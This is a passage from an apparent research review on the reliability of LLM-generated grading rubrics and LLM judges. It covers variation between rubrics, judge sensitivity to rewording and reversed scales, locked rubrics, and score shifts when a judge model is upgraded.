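The clearest measurement comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code for each of 100 programming tasks and wrote three independent rubrics per task. GPT-5.4 then used the rubrics to grade patches (proposed code changes) from fifteen AI coding systems.

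The three sets of rubrics were almost identical in length and weighting. They averaged 10.4 to 10.5 criteria per rubric, and the share of weight given to each of four broad categories differed by at most half a percentage point. But the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the full benchmark of 500 tasks, patches that passed the software tests averaged 0.84 and those that failed averaged 0.51, so a new rubric typically moved a score by a third of that gap.

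Gerek and colleagues also had the judge grade four patches per task five times with each rubric. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.020 when the judge reran the same rubric and 0.081 between rubrics. Judging noise adds very little to the second figure, because it compares averages of five gradings. Kendall's coefficient between two rankings of the four patches averaged 0.96 when the rubric stayed the same and about 0.74 when it changed. Two rubrics put all four patches in the same order for only about a third of the tasks. A developer who tests reliability by rerunning the judge with the same rubric would therefore miss most of the variation.

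Much of this variation averages out over many tasks, so a benchmark average is much more reliable than the score for a single task. On the 77 tasks that had both working and failing patches, the chance that a rubric scored a working patch above a failing one was 84.2%, 84.2% and 81.8% for the three sets. If the differences between rubrics are random, averaging the scores from four rubrics would halve the spread. At a median cost of 25 cents per rubric, that seems worth doing whenever a single score matters.

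Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *RUBAS*, a method for training AI agents to use tools safely. GPT-5.1 wrote five rubrics for each of 200 tasks, and each rubric was used to grade eight attempts. A program checks nearly all of the criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, so the judge adds hardly any noise. Average scores from two rubrics for the same task differed by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

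The difference was 0.17 for harmless and sensitive tasks but 0.07 for harmful ones, perhaps because a good rubric for a harmful request mostly requires a refusal. These figures compare averages of eight attempts, so they probably understate the variation for individual attempts. The method also fixes the weights of its four main dimensions, which removes one source of variation.

Studies that compare only the headings of rubrics, not the text of the criteria, find more stability. In *CriticGen* (2026), the dimension names of two rubrics generated from the same question differed in wording by only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means identical. *RubricRM* (2026), a system for judging generated and edited images, sampled five rubrics per instruction and found an average similarity of 0.76 between their dimensions for image generation. But rubrics for different instructions of the same type had a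 similarity of 0.60. Correcting for that baseline, as kappa corrects for chance, reduces 0.76 to about 0.41.

Stock criteria cause some of this background similarity. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains models on medical conversations, found that one generator repeated phrases such as "Uses clear and concise language" word for word in many unrelated cases. Two rubrics that share this criterion may have nothing else in common.

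### GER-Eval: five models and three prompts

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) varied both the prompt and the model. In its framework, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for four datasets: answers to instructions (HelpSteer2), news summaries (SummEval), summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed) and conversation (USR). The prompt contained a task description alone, the description with sample inputs, or the description with sample inputs and a good and a bad output for each. Each list of criteria applied to a whole dataset rather than a single case.

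The models usually wrote five to eight criteria per list, a count the study calls breadth. Uniqueness is the share of criteria left after near-duplicates are merged, and it ranged from 33% to 100%. Alignment is the share of the remaining criteria that GPT-4o could match to an item in the dataset's human rubric. The table gives alignment as a percentage, first for prompts with only the description and then for prompts with examples.

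| Dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mixtral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 83 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 75 | 83 / 100 |
| SummEval | 80 / 75 | 40 / 20 | 67 / 67 | 67 / 33 | 50 / 50 |
| SumPubMed | 100 / 60 | 83 / 67 | 50 / 33 | 100 / 75 | 33 / 75 |
| USR | 80 / 83 | 100 / 83 | 75 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 83 |

Only 17 of the 40 alignment values exceed 80%, and none of those is for SummEval, although the paper says alignment is above 80% on most datasets. Average alignment is lower on SummEval (55%) than on SumPubMed (68%), which the paper names as the lowest. Individual values are unreliable because the lists are so short. GPT-4o-mini's 20%, for example, is one criterion out of five.

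Alignment in GER-Eval is still much higher than in RubricBench, where at most 46% of generated criteria matched a human one, mainly because GER-Eval compares broad dimensions of quality. "Accuracy" will match almost any human item about correctness, but "asks for the missing interest rate" matches only if the human author noticed the same gap in the same request. Alignment also doesn't account for omissions, so a model that wrote only "coherence" for SummEval would score 100%, although the human rubric also covers consistency, fluency and relevance.

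Changing the prompt had no consistent effect on alignment, averaged here over the four datasets:

| Model | Description only | With sample inputs | With good and bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73% | 75% | 94% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 77% | 65% |

Some of these changes are large, but the results include only one list per model, dataset and prompt, and the models generated those lists with some randomness. Running the same prompt again might have changed the numbers as much.

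The names of the criteria are a better guide to whether the models agree, and at this general level different models write much the same criteria. The 60 lists contain 356 criteria under 74 names, and seven of those names (relevance, coherence, accuracy, engagement, clarity, conciseness and completeness) account for 63% of the criteria.

Siro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evaluation is "consistent within models but fragmented across them", based mostly on how the models *applied* criteria. To test consistency, they had each model score the same outputs with its own rubric, once with examples in the prompt and once without. They describe most of the correlations as above 0.8, but only 8 of 20 are, and the average is 0.71. The average with human rubrics was 0.76, so the models were no more consistent when they used their own criteria.

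To test consistency across models, the study had other models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. On conversation, the intraclass correlation between the models' scores was 0.73 to 0.81 for the criteria in Llama's rubric and 0.40 to 0.78 for those in GPT-4o's, where creativity was lowest. On biomedical summaries, the correlation never exceeded 0.20 with either rubric. It was also low, at 0.10 to 0.31, when the models applied human criteria to those summaries without examples, so the low agreement seems to be due more to the task than to who wrote the rubric.

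In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite GER-Eval as evidence against writing a rubric once and using it with every model. The conversation results suggest otherwise, since models agreed at least as well on Llama's criteria as on most of the human ones.

### Asking for more criteria

A prompt can also change how many criteria the generator writes. In a preliminary comparison on 44 programming tasks, Gerek and colleagues tried three ways of setting rubric length, which produced averages of 10, 12 and 23 criteria. All three sets of rubrics scored working patches above failing ones about 75% of the time.

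*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that pass rates fell sharply as checklists got longer. In one test, 20.8% of correct reports passed with the first four checks of a generated checklist, but only 2.1% passed with the first eight. In another, extending a generic checklist from three checks to ten cut the share of faithful answers that passed by 36 percentage points, while raising the share of bad answers caught by at most 4 points.

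These findings are compatible because, when work has to pass every check, each added check is another chance to fail, even if the ranking hardly changes. For example, a letter with a 95% chance of passing each independent check has an 81% chance of passing four checks and a 54% chance of passing twelve. A developer who asks for "a thorough rubric" instead of "a short rubric" may therefore see little change in which system wins but a large change in how many letters pass.

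### Changing the model that writes the rubric

Loye and colleagues compared single rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B with a human-revised reference for the same 200 tasks. The average distances from the reference scores were 0.115, 0.127 and 0.136, which the team takes as support for using GPT-5.1. But people had made the reference by editing GPT-5.1's rubrics, which favors that model. Its lead over Gemini is also only about a tenth of the 0.12 by which its own scores differ from one run to the next.

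Some differences are larger than the overall averages. Qwen's rubrics were the closest to the reference on harmless tasks (0.110) and the furthest from it on sensitive ones (0.247), where the agent has to balance caution against helpfulness. We expect models to differ most on such tasks because there are several defensible ways to strike that balance.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that seven general-purpose models wrote for 700 requests in health, finance, law and research. For each request, one judge applied every model's rubric to the same eight answers. The Spearman correlation between the resulting ranking and the ranking under experts' rubrics ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.43 for GPT-5.2. Since the answers and the judge were the same, it matters which model writes the rubric. These figures don't measure how closely any two models agree with each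 other, though.

The model that writes the criteria can also affect how consistently a judge applies them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 applied 100 criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 from the smaller Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with Qwen's criteria being vaguer.

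None of these experiments had several models each write several rubrics for the same cases. That design would show directly whether switching from GPT-5.1 to Gemini changes the scores more than running GPT-5.1 again does. Without it, much of the apparent difference between models may well be ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

### Using agreement to train a generator

If samples differ because each one captures only part of what matters, a generator could learn from the differences. This is the idea behind *GenRubric*, which trains a rubric generator on requests without any human labels:

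1. The generator writes eight rubrics for a request.
2. A second model writes one answer for each rubric, trying to satisfy it.
3. The second model also grades every answer with every rubric.
4. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it scores well under all the rubrics.

In symbols, the main reward for rubric i is

rᵢ = (1/m) × (sᵢ₁/P₁ + sᵢ₂/P₂ + … + sᵢₘ/Pₘ)

where m is the number of valid rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric j gives to the answer written for rubric i, and Pⱼ is the highest score possible under rubric j.

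With only Monday's and Tuesday's rubrics in the group, the letter written for Monday's would score 4/4 and 1/4, a reward of 0.625. A letter written for a rubric that combined all seven criteria would get full marks under both. The reward therefore pushes the generator towards complete rubrics. Other, smaller rewards favour criteria that distinguish between answers, and a penalty discourages redundant criteria.

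The method works fairly well. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, the main reward alone raised the correlation with experts' rankings from 0.324 to 0.438, and the full set of rewards raised it to 0.452, slightly above GPT-5.2's. Some of the gain may come from the length of the trained generator's rubrics, which were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, because an answer written to meet more requirements will usually meet more of those in other rubrics too.

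### What agreement cannot detect

If none of the eight rubrics for a customer's question about returns checks the deadline, an answer with the wrong deadline can get full marks on all of them, and so can the right answer. If only one rubric checks it, the right answer gains almost no advantage, because the other seven give no credit for the correct deadline.

The best rubric can get the lowest reward. The savings question from RubricBench gives no interest rate. Suppose seven rubrics require a figure and one requires the answer to ask for the rate. If each answer gets full marks from rubrics that share its approach and zero from the rest, the seven rubrics each get a reward of 7/8 and the other gets 1/8. Training would then make the generator less likely to write the criterion that the human annotators wanted. Real scores would be less extreme, but the rubric that asks for the rate would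 still get a lower reward.

The *GenRubric* experiments measure agreement with experts' rankings, not omissions that all samples share, so we don't know how often such omissions occur. There are reasons to think they aren't rare. On RubricBench, drawing more rubrics from the same model barely improved its judgements. The *GenRubric* generator also learned its basic skills from about 207,000 mostly machine-written rubrics, so its samples are likely to share omissions inherited from those rubrics. When Chen, Li and colleagues compared only the three answers that experts' rubrics scored highest, the correlation fell from 0.452 to 0.209. Close answers are harder to rank in any case, but we would also expect this drop if the samples agreed on the obvious requirements and missed the finer ones.

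Taking rubrics from several companies' models would help with omissions that only one model makes, but not with habits the models share. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared rubrics from 14 AI sources with human ones for 100 moral cases, and three judge models all rated the human criteria as the least general by a wide margin. The judges may share the other models' standard for what counts as general, but the result suggests that models tend to leave out the same kind of case-specific detail. To find such gaps, a shop needs information from outside the models, such as customers' complaints about earlier letters.

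## Do verdicts survive a rewording of the criteria?

Two runs of a generator may both produce a criterion requiring an apology but word it differently. If the judge interprets the two wordings differently, the scores will vary even though the requirement is the same. This could explain part of the variation that Gerek and colleagues found between rubrics for the same programming task, since their rubrics differed in wording as well as content.

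A judge should be stable, keeping its verdict when only the wording of a criterion changes, and sensitive, changing its verdict when the criterion's meaning changes. Suppose a judge grades letter A, which explains the refusal but does not apologise, against three versions of one criterion.

| Criterion | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises to the customer | not met | not met |
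| Offers the customer an apology | not met | met |
| Does not apologise to the customer | met | not met |

The second row shows that this judge isn't stable, and the third shows that it isn't sensitive either.

Testing only one of these properties can be misleading. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable. A judge that tosses a coin would change half of its verdicts when a criterion is reversed, but it would do the same when the prompt is unchanged, so researchers need to rerun the judge with an identical prompt for comparison. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test kit for judges, makes both harmless and meaningful edits, but only to the answer, not the rubric.

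The experiments below concern how judges apply criteria, not how generators write them.

### Five wordings of the same prompt

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took established judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. One paraphrase changed the criterion for a chatbot's reply from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models then graded the same work with all five versions. The experiment covered 12 datasets and 825 combinations of task, model and prompt.

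When the models ran an identical prompt five times, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Between the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table but 0.24 in its text. Agreement was highest (0.69) when the judge checked whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, and much lower (0.28) for general ratings of open-ended answers. Ten people who graded with the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

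The paraphrases were not perfectly equivalent. Human raters gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for setting the same task. For example, a reply in dense legal language could be "understandable" without being "easy to comprehend". Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be correct. But these differences in meaning can't explain most of the drop, because the human graders worked from the same wordings and still largely agreed.

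How large the drop seems also depends on what it is compared with. Subasic and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, rerunning an identical prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39, so rewording the criteria changed the verdicts about as much as ordinary sampling does at that setting.

Low agreement on individual scores did not always change which system won. Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement, so it can be low even when the ranking is steady. In one test of open-ended conversation, four models ranked in the same order under all five prompts. On a set of factual questions, however, one model ranked anywhere from first to fourth depending on the prompt, and Kendall's coefficient between the rankings averaged 0.18. This is probably because the four models were nearly tied, so a few changed verdicts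 were enough to reorder them.

One remedy is to grade with several wordings and combine the results. On three datasets with human scores, the best single prompt correlated with those scores at 0.44 to 0.49, and the average of all five prompts at 0.54 to 0.55. Subasic and colleagues recommend accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agree on it, which gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. But that rule leaves out cases without a majority. When the team used the average for those cases, the correlation was lower than with plain averaging on two of the three datasets. They also acknowledge that the gains may come partly from grading five times, whatever the wording.

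### Rewrites that people checked

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both stability and sensitivity on the same judges. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, which served as the rubric, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. A model rewrote the policy by changing sentence structure, swapping synonyms such as "must not" and "is prohibited from", or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions.

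Weng and colleagues tested sensitivity by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, a strict policy might forbid "any violation", and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Verdicts changed on rerun | Further changes after equivalent rewrites | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
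| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The middle column shows why the rerun matters. GPT-5.4 mini changed many verdicts after the criteria were reworded, but it changed nearly as many when it was rerun with nothing altered.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that judges respond much more strongly to real changes in a policy than to meaningless rewrites, although the paper concludes that they react to both "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Switching to the lenient policy changed between a third and two thirds of the verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The largest effect of any equivalent rewrite was 10.4 points, for Gemini when the sentence structure changed. Moving the exceptions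 had an effect of 9.1 points for DeepSeek and 6.4 for Claude Haiku. The policy's content affects these judges' verdicts, but so does its layout.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun. The study still rates it "fragile" because 31% of its verdict changes occurred when a clear-cut case was judged after an equivalent rewrite. That rating seems unfair. Half of the cases in the main sample were clear-cut and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent, so random changes would fall into this group about 30% of the time.

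GPT-5.4 mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first safety policy but the least steady under the second. A developer therefore can't test a judge on one rubric and assume it will be as stable on the next. This is worrying for generated rubrics because nearly every case has a new rubric that nobody has tested.

### Turning the scale upside down

The numbers on a grading scale are only labels, so changing them should not change the standard. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can apply the same standard when the numbers change. They reversed the numbering so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and kept the description of each level.

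To compare the two sets of scores, they converted the reversed ones back. On a scale from 1 to 5, the converted score is 6 minus the judge's score. They also ran the normal scale twice, and measured

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between the normal and the converted reversed run

The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and in 30 it exceeded 0.02, the team's margin for noise. Only GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench had no deficit.

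The second normal run is needed to separate the effect of reversing the scale from a model's ordinary inconsistency. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 gave the same score in both directions about equally often, 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But Gemma repeated its own scores on the normal scale 97.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.4. Reversing the scale therefore reduced agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. On a ten-point scale, the reduction for Gemma was 33 percentage points.

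These judges mostly applied the reversed scale correctly. A judge that still used the original scale would give an excellent answer a 5, which converts to 1, and agreement would collapse. The agreement measure also counts only exact matches, so a change from 4 to 5 lowers it as much as a change from 1 to 5. Reversing the scale can still affect rankings, however. When GPT-4o-mini graded one benchmark in both directions, Kendall's coefficient between its two rankings of systems was only 0.29, although five of the other six judges produced identical rankings in both directions.

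Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two directions. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but by at most 0.04, and it means scoring each response twice. Averaging also doesn't require the judge to read either scale correctly.

Reversal did less damage to six of the seven judges when they checked a summary's facts against its source than when they rated its coherence or relevance. Judgements about evidence were also the steadiest in the Prompt Lottery results. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against a text, though they note exceptions such as safety, which had explicit criteria but a large deficit. If they are right, "gives the 30-day deadline" should survive rewording better than "is helpful". The reversal experiment did not cover yes/no verdicts, so its figures apply mainly to rubrics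 with graded marks, such as the 0-to-4 marks in *DEEPRUBRIC*.

### Reversing the criterion

The most alarming result on sensitivity comes from Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench and had the small model Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of a criterion for each. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged the same answer under the original criterion and the reversed one. Its verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. (Gemma and Llama wrote the answers and did no judging.)

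If each reversal were an exact negation, every verdict should have changed. For example, an answer either mentions the dose or doesn't, so it must meet one of the two criteria. But a model asked to reverse a criterion may write an opposite instead. The opposite of "advises going to hospital at once" could be "advises staying at home", and an answer that advises neither fails both. The team checked by hand that the reversals preserved the intended contrast, but both negations and opposites could pass that check.

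The detailed results suggest that this matters a lot. For Gemma's answers, the judge chose "not met" both times in 82.4% of pairs. This could be correct if the criteria were opposites, since a vague answer might meet neither. The judge chose "met" both times in only 0.8% of pairs, which is nearly always a mistake with either kind of reversal. For Llama's answers, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%. The judge may therefore have wrongly kept its verdict in anywhere from 1% to 83% of the Gemma pairs, and the experiment can't narrow this range.

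A second test by the same team is harder to dismiss. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. In 17.8% of the pairs, it passed the answer meant to violate the criterion and failed the other. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but a competent judge should separate the two groups far better than this.

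Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and developers now use much stronger judges. The newer models in the safety study almost always reacted in the right direction to a more lenient policy, which we would not expect from Qwen's results. Still, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) suggests that low sensitivity isn't limited to old models. Seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits but reacted to only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56.1%. The study compared the judges at settings where each ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, which also makes them more likely to miss real changes.

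A better version of the reversal test would use exact negations and a current model as judge. People would first decide which of the two criteria each answer meets, so that a flaw in the answer would not be mistaken for the judge's error. The result would matter in practice because many rubrics contain criteria that describe faults. If a judge overlooks the "not" in "does not blame the customer", it will reward letters that do blame the customer.

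### Predicting a verdict without reading the answer

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier also did better than chance on criteria for research reports.

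They take this as a sign that a criterion's phrasing influences the verdict independently of the answer. That may be so, but a perfect judge's verdicts would also be predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every refund letter states the decision, and few name the exact condition the customer failed to meet, so anyone who knows this can predict most verdicts on those two criteria without opening a letter. Bagaria and colleagues recognise the problem and ran the reversal tests partly to address it, but those tests have the weaknesses described above.

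Physicians' verdicts on the same answers would help settle the question. If a classifier could predict them from the criteria as well as it predicts the model's verdicts, difficulty would be enough to explain the result. If it predicted the model's verdicts much better, the model would probably be reacting to the phrasing.

### Locking the rubric

If a judge reacts to wording, one solution is to choose a wording and never change it. This is part of RULERS, a scoring system that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. It works in three stages:

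1. **Lock.** A model turns a human-written rubric into a detailed specification. It contains the qualities to assess, a checklist for each quality, descriptions of the score levels, and rules on what counts as evidence. The system saves this text with a hash, a short code that reveals any later alteration, and uses the same specification for every piece of work in the task.
2. **Grade.** The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the work. A program checks the citations against the text where it can. The marks for each quality are then added up and rescaled.
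3. **Calibrate.** Using 200 examples that people have scored, the system learns how to convert the judge's marks into scores on the human scale.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with the original rubric, with its criteria in reverse order, and with a paraphrase, using GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Its agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady on four datasets of essays, summaries and short descriptions, while agreement tended to shift more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The difference was smaller for the short descriptions, whose rubric was already simple.

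This result is limited evidence of stability because it compares overall agreement with people, not individual scores. A judge could score many essays differently after a paraphrase and still agree with people equally well on average. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of locking the specification. A rival method without a locked specification was fairly steady too, which Hong and colleagues attribute to how it adjusts its scores afterwards.

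In a separate test, they removed the locked specification and had the judge interpret the original rubric each time. Weighted kappa with human scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07. None of these drops is clearly larger than the sampling error, but kappa fell on all four datasets.

Locking can't repair a bad rubric. If the human rubric is vague or leaves something out, the specification will probably have the same problem, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The model that writes the specification can also misread the rubric, and the system will then apply the mistake to every piece of work. Since the model might write a different specification on another day, locking fixes one interpretation without showing that it is right. The hash only guarantees that the text stays the same, so it doesn't prevent the judge from consistently reading "offers an apology" too generously.

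Someone will eventually want to correct a locked rubric. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits can shift a judge's preferences in other domains even when the edits pass benchmark validation.

Locking is also less useful when a generator writes a new rubric for each case. A shop could lock the rubric for one complaint to compare the draft replies to that complaint more fairly. But the next complaint would bring a new rubric in new words, and the shop would not have 200 human-scored replies to calibrate it with. It would be more practical to have a model paraphrase each criterion a few times and flag any criterion on which the judge's verdict changes more often across paraphrases than across reruns of the same wording. The shop could then rewrite the flagged criteria to name something the judge can check, such as the 30-day deadline.

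## What changes when a newer model takes over the grading?

A shop that has locked its rubric still needs a model to apply it, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A new version may score the same letters differently, which is called a version shift. Anyone who compares this month's scores with last month's may then think the letters have changed when only the model has.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models grade the same research proposals with the same rubric. Strictness shifted in both directions, although many developers assume that newer judges are stricter. One of the new versions could barely tell the proposals apart.

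### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe version v of a judge with the formula

sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ)

Here x is a proposal and z(x) is a list of assessments of it, one for each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The list wᵥ contains the weight this version gives each criterion, and the dot means multiplying each assessment by its weight and adding the results. The constant bᵥ makes the judge generally strict or generous. The function gᵥ converts the total into the score the judge reports, and higher totals always get higher scores.

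When a rubric requires one overall score, the judge has to weight each quality, and a newer version can weight them differently even if the rubric hasn't changed. This is much like the weighted average in the refund example, except that the weights are hidden inside the model.

Suppose the old judge gives soundness a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of 1, adds no constant, and reports the total unchanged. The last three columns each show a possible replacement.

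| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | New judge adds 2 | New judge swaps the weights | New judge always reports 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

If the new judge scores everything 2 points higher than the old one did, the gaps between scores stay the same. The shop can add 2 to the old scores and compare them with the new ones.

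Swapping the weights puts Q ahead of P. A formula for converting old scores into new ones would have to turn 9 into 6 and 8 into 10, so a higher old score would become a lower new one. Reversing the scale doesn't help either, because P must stay above R. Even an arbitrary conversion table fails once there are more proposals. A fourth proposal with 3 for soundness and 2 for novelty would get 8 from the old judge, just like Q, but 7 from the new judge, and no table can convert 8 into both 10 and 7. The only remedies are to regrade the old proposals with the new judge or to keep the old judge.

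The judge in the last column has lost its resolution, meaning its ability to give different scores to proposals of different quality. No conversion can recover those differences from its scores, so the developer should not use this judge.

Zhang and Yang prove the general version of this result. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by some positive number c, the conversion

h(s) = gₙ(c × (gₒ⁻¹(s) − bₒ) + bₙ)

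always works, where o stands for the old judge and n for the new one. It recovers the old total from the old score, rescales it, and then applies the new constant and the new reporting function. If the weights are not proportional and the proposals are varied enough, the two judges will agree on the order of some pairs and disagree on others, so no conversion that preserves or reverses the order can work.

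The proof assumes that both versions make the same assessments and differ only in how they combine and report them. Zhang and Yang's own data suggest that this is not quite true.

### Three upgrades

The study used 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already scored their soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed the main pool. Zhang and Yang used fixed copies of each model so that no provider could alter a judge during the study. They also registered the analysis before collecting the scores it covered.

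The shifts below are in standard deviations. The table also gives Kendall's coefficient between the old and new rankings, and between two rankings by the same version.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Kendall, old vs new | Kendall, same version twice (old / new) | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 37% |
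| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 59% |

Upgrading Qwen mostly shifted its scores by a constant amount. The upgrade replaced 37% of the top proposals, but each version also replaced about a quarter of its own top proposals when it graded the pool a second time. A conversion formula fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. Zhang and Yang treat this as a limit of recalibration, but for Qwen much of that variation is probably noise, because when both versions graded the pool again, the differences between their scores for each proposal correlated at only 0.25 with those from the first round.

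Gemma's average shift on the pool was not clearly different from zero, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. This reversal doesn't show that the order changed, as the paper takes it to, because stretching the scale would also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones without changing their order. The Kendall coefficients are better evidence of a changed order, since the two versions agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself.

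This reordering may well be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer should want the order to change if the old one was poor, although Zhang and Yang class a changed order as a failure. Even if the new order is better, the old and new scores can't go into the same ranking.

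Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. With 86% of pairs tied, the selection of the top 30% depends heavily on the rule for breaking ties. The 59% turnover in that group is not far from the 70% that a random selection would produce. The exact figure probably means little, because figures in an appendix imply about 34%.

The new Mistral wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave nearly all the proposals the same score. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, whereas Mistral 3.1 did not. A checklist might therefore have prevented the near-identical scores, because a program would have calculated each score by adding up the model's separate verdicts, but the study did not test this.

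Paraphrasing the grading prompt partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores. On the anchors, the most common score's share of the total fell from 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. On a set of 48 pieces of code, the scores did not collapse, and the most common one made up 31% of the total, so a judge that works well on one task may be useless on another.

### Why the same facts didn't close the gap

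A newer judge may score differently because it was trained on more information. Its training data might include evidence that a proposed method has already failed, for example, or the published paper itself. If so, giving the older and newer judges the same information should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang gave Qwen and Gemma packets of neutral facts that another model had extracted from each proposal, such as which algorithm it would modify and which datasets it would use. As a control, they used placebo packets of general background with no information about the proposal. The real facts narrowed the gap between versions by 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.03 for Gemma, while the placebo packets narrowed it by 0.17 and 0.11. The packets' small effect therefore seems to come from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text contains.

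Zhang and Yang's interpretation is that the versions respond differently to the same information. That is plausible, but these facts were a weak test because they covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had identified. A list of datasets will not help a judge identify a method's main weakness. Lists of defects covered 29% of the flaws and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but they had little effect for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no benefit. Complete lists written by experts might do better.

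Model versions can also differ in how much irrelevant criticism affects their scores. When a clean proposal came with a list of defects from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by an average of 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30.

### Do new versions look for different things?

A score can change because the new judge scores the same assessment differently or because it identifies different strengths and faults. To separate these causes, Zhang and Yang had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compare the old and new explanations for about 200 proposals per upgrade. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the two explanations gave essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. When scores differed, the old and new versions of Gemma and Mistral mostly cited different defects.

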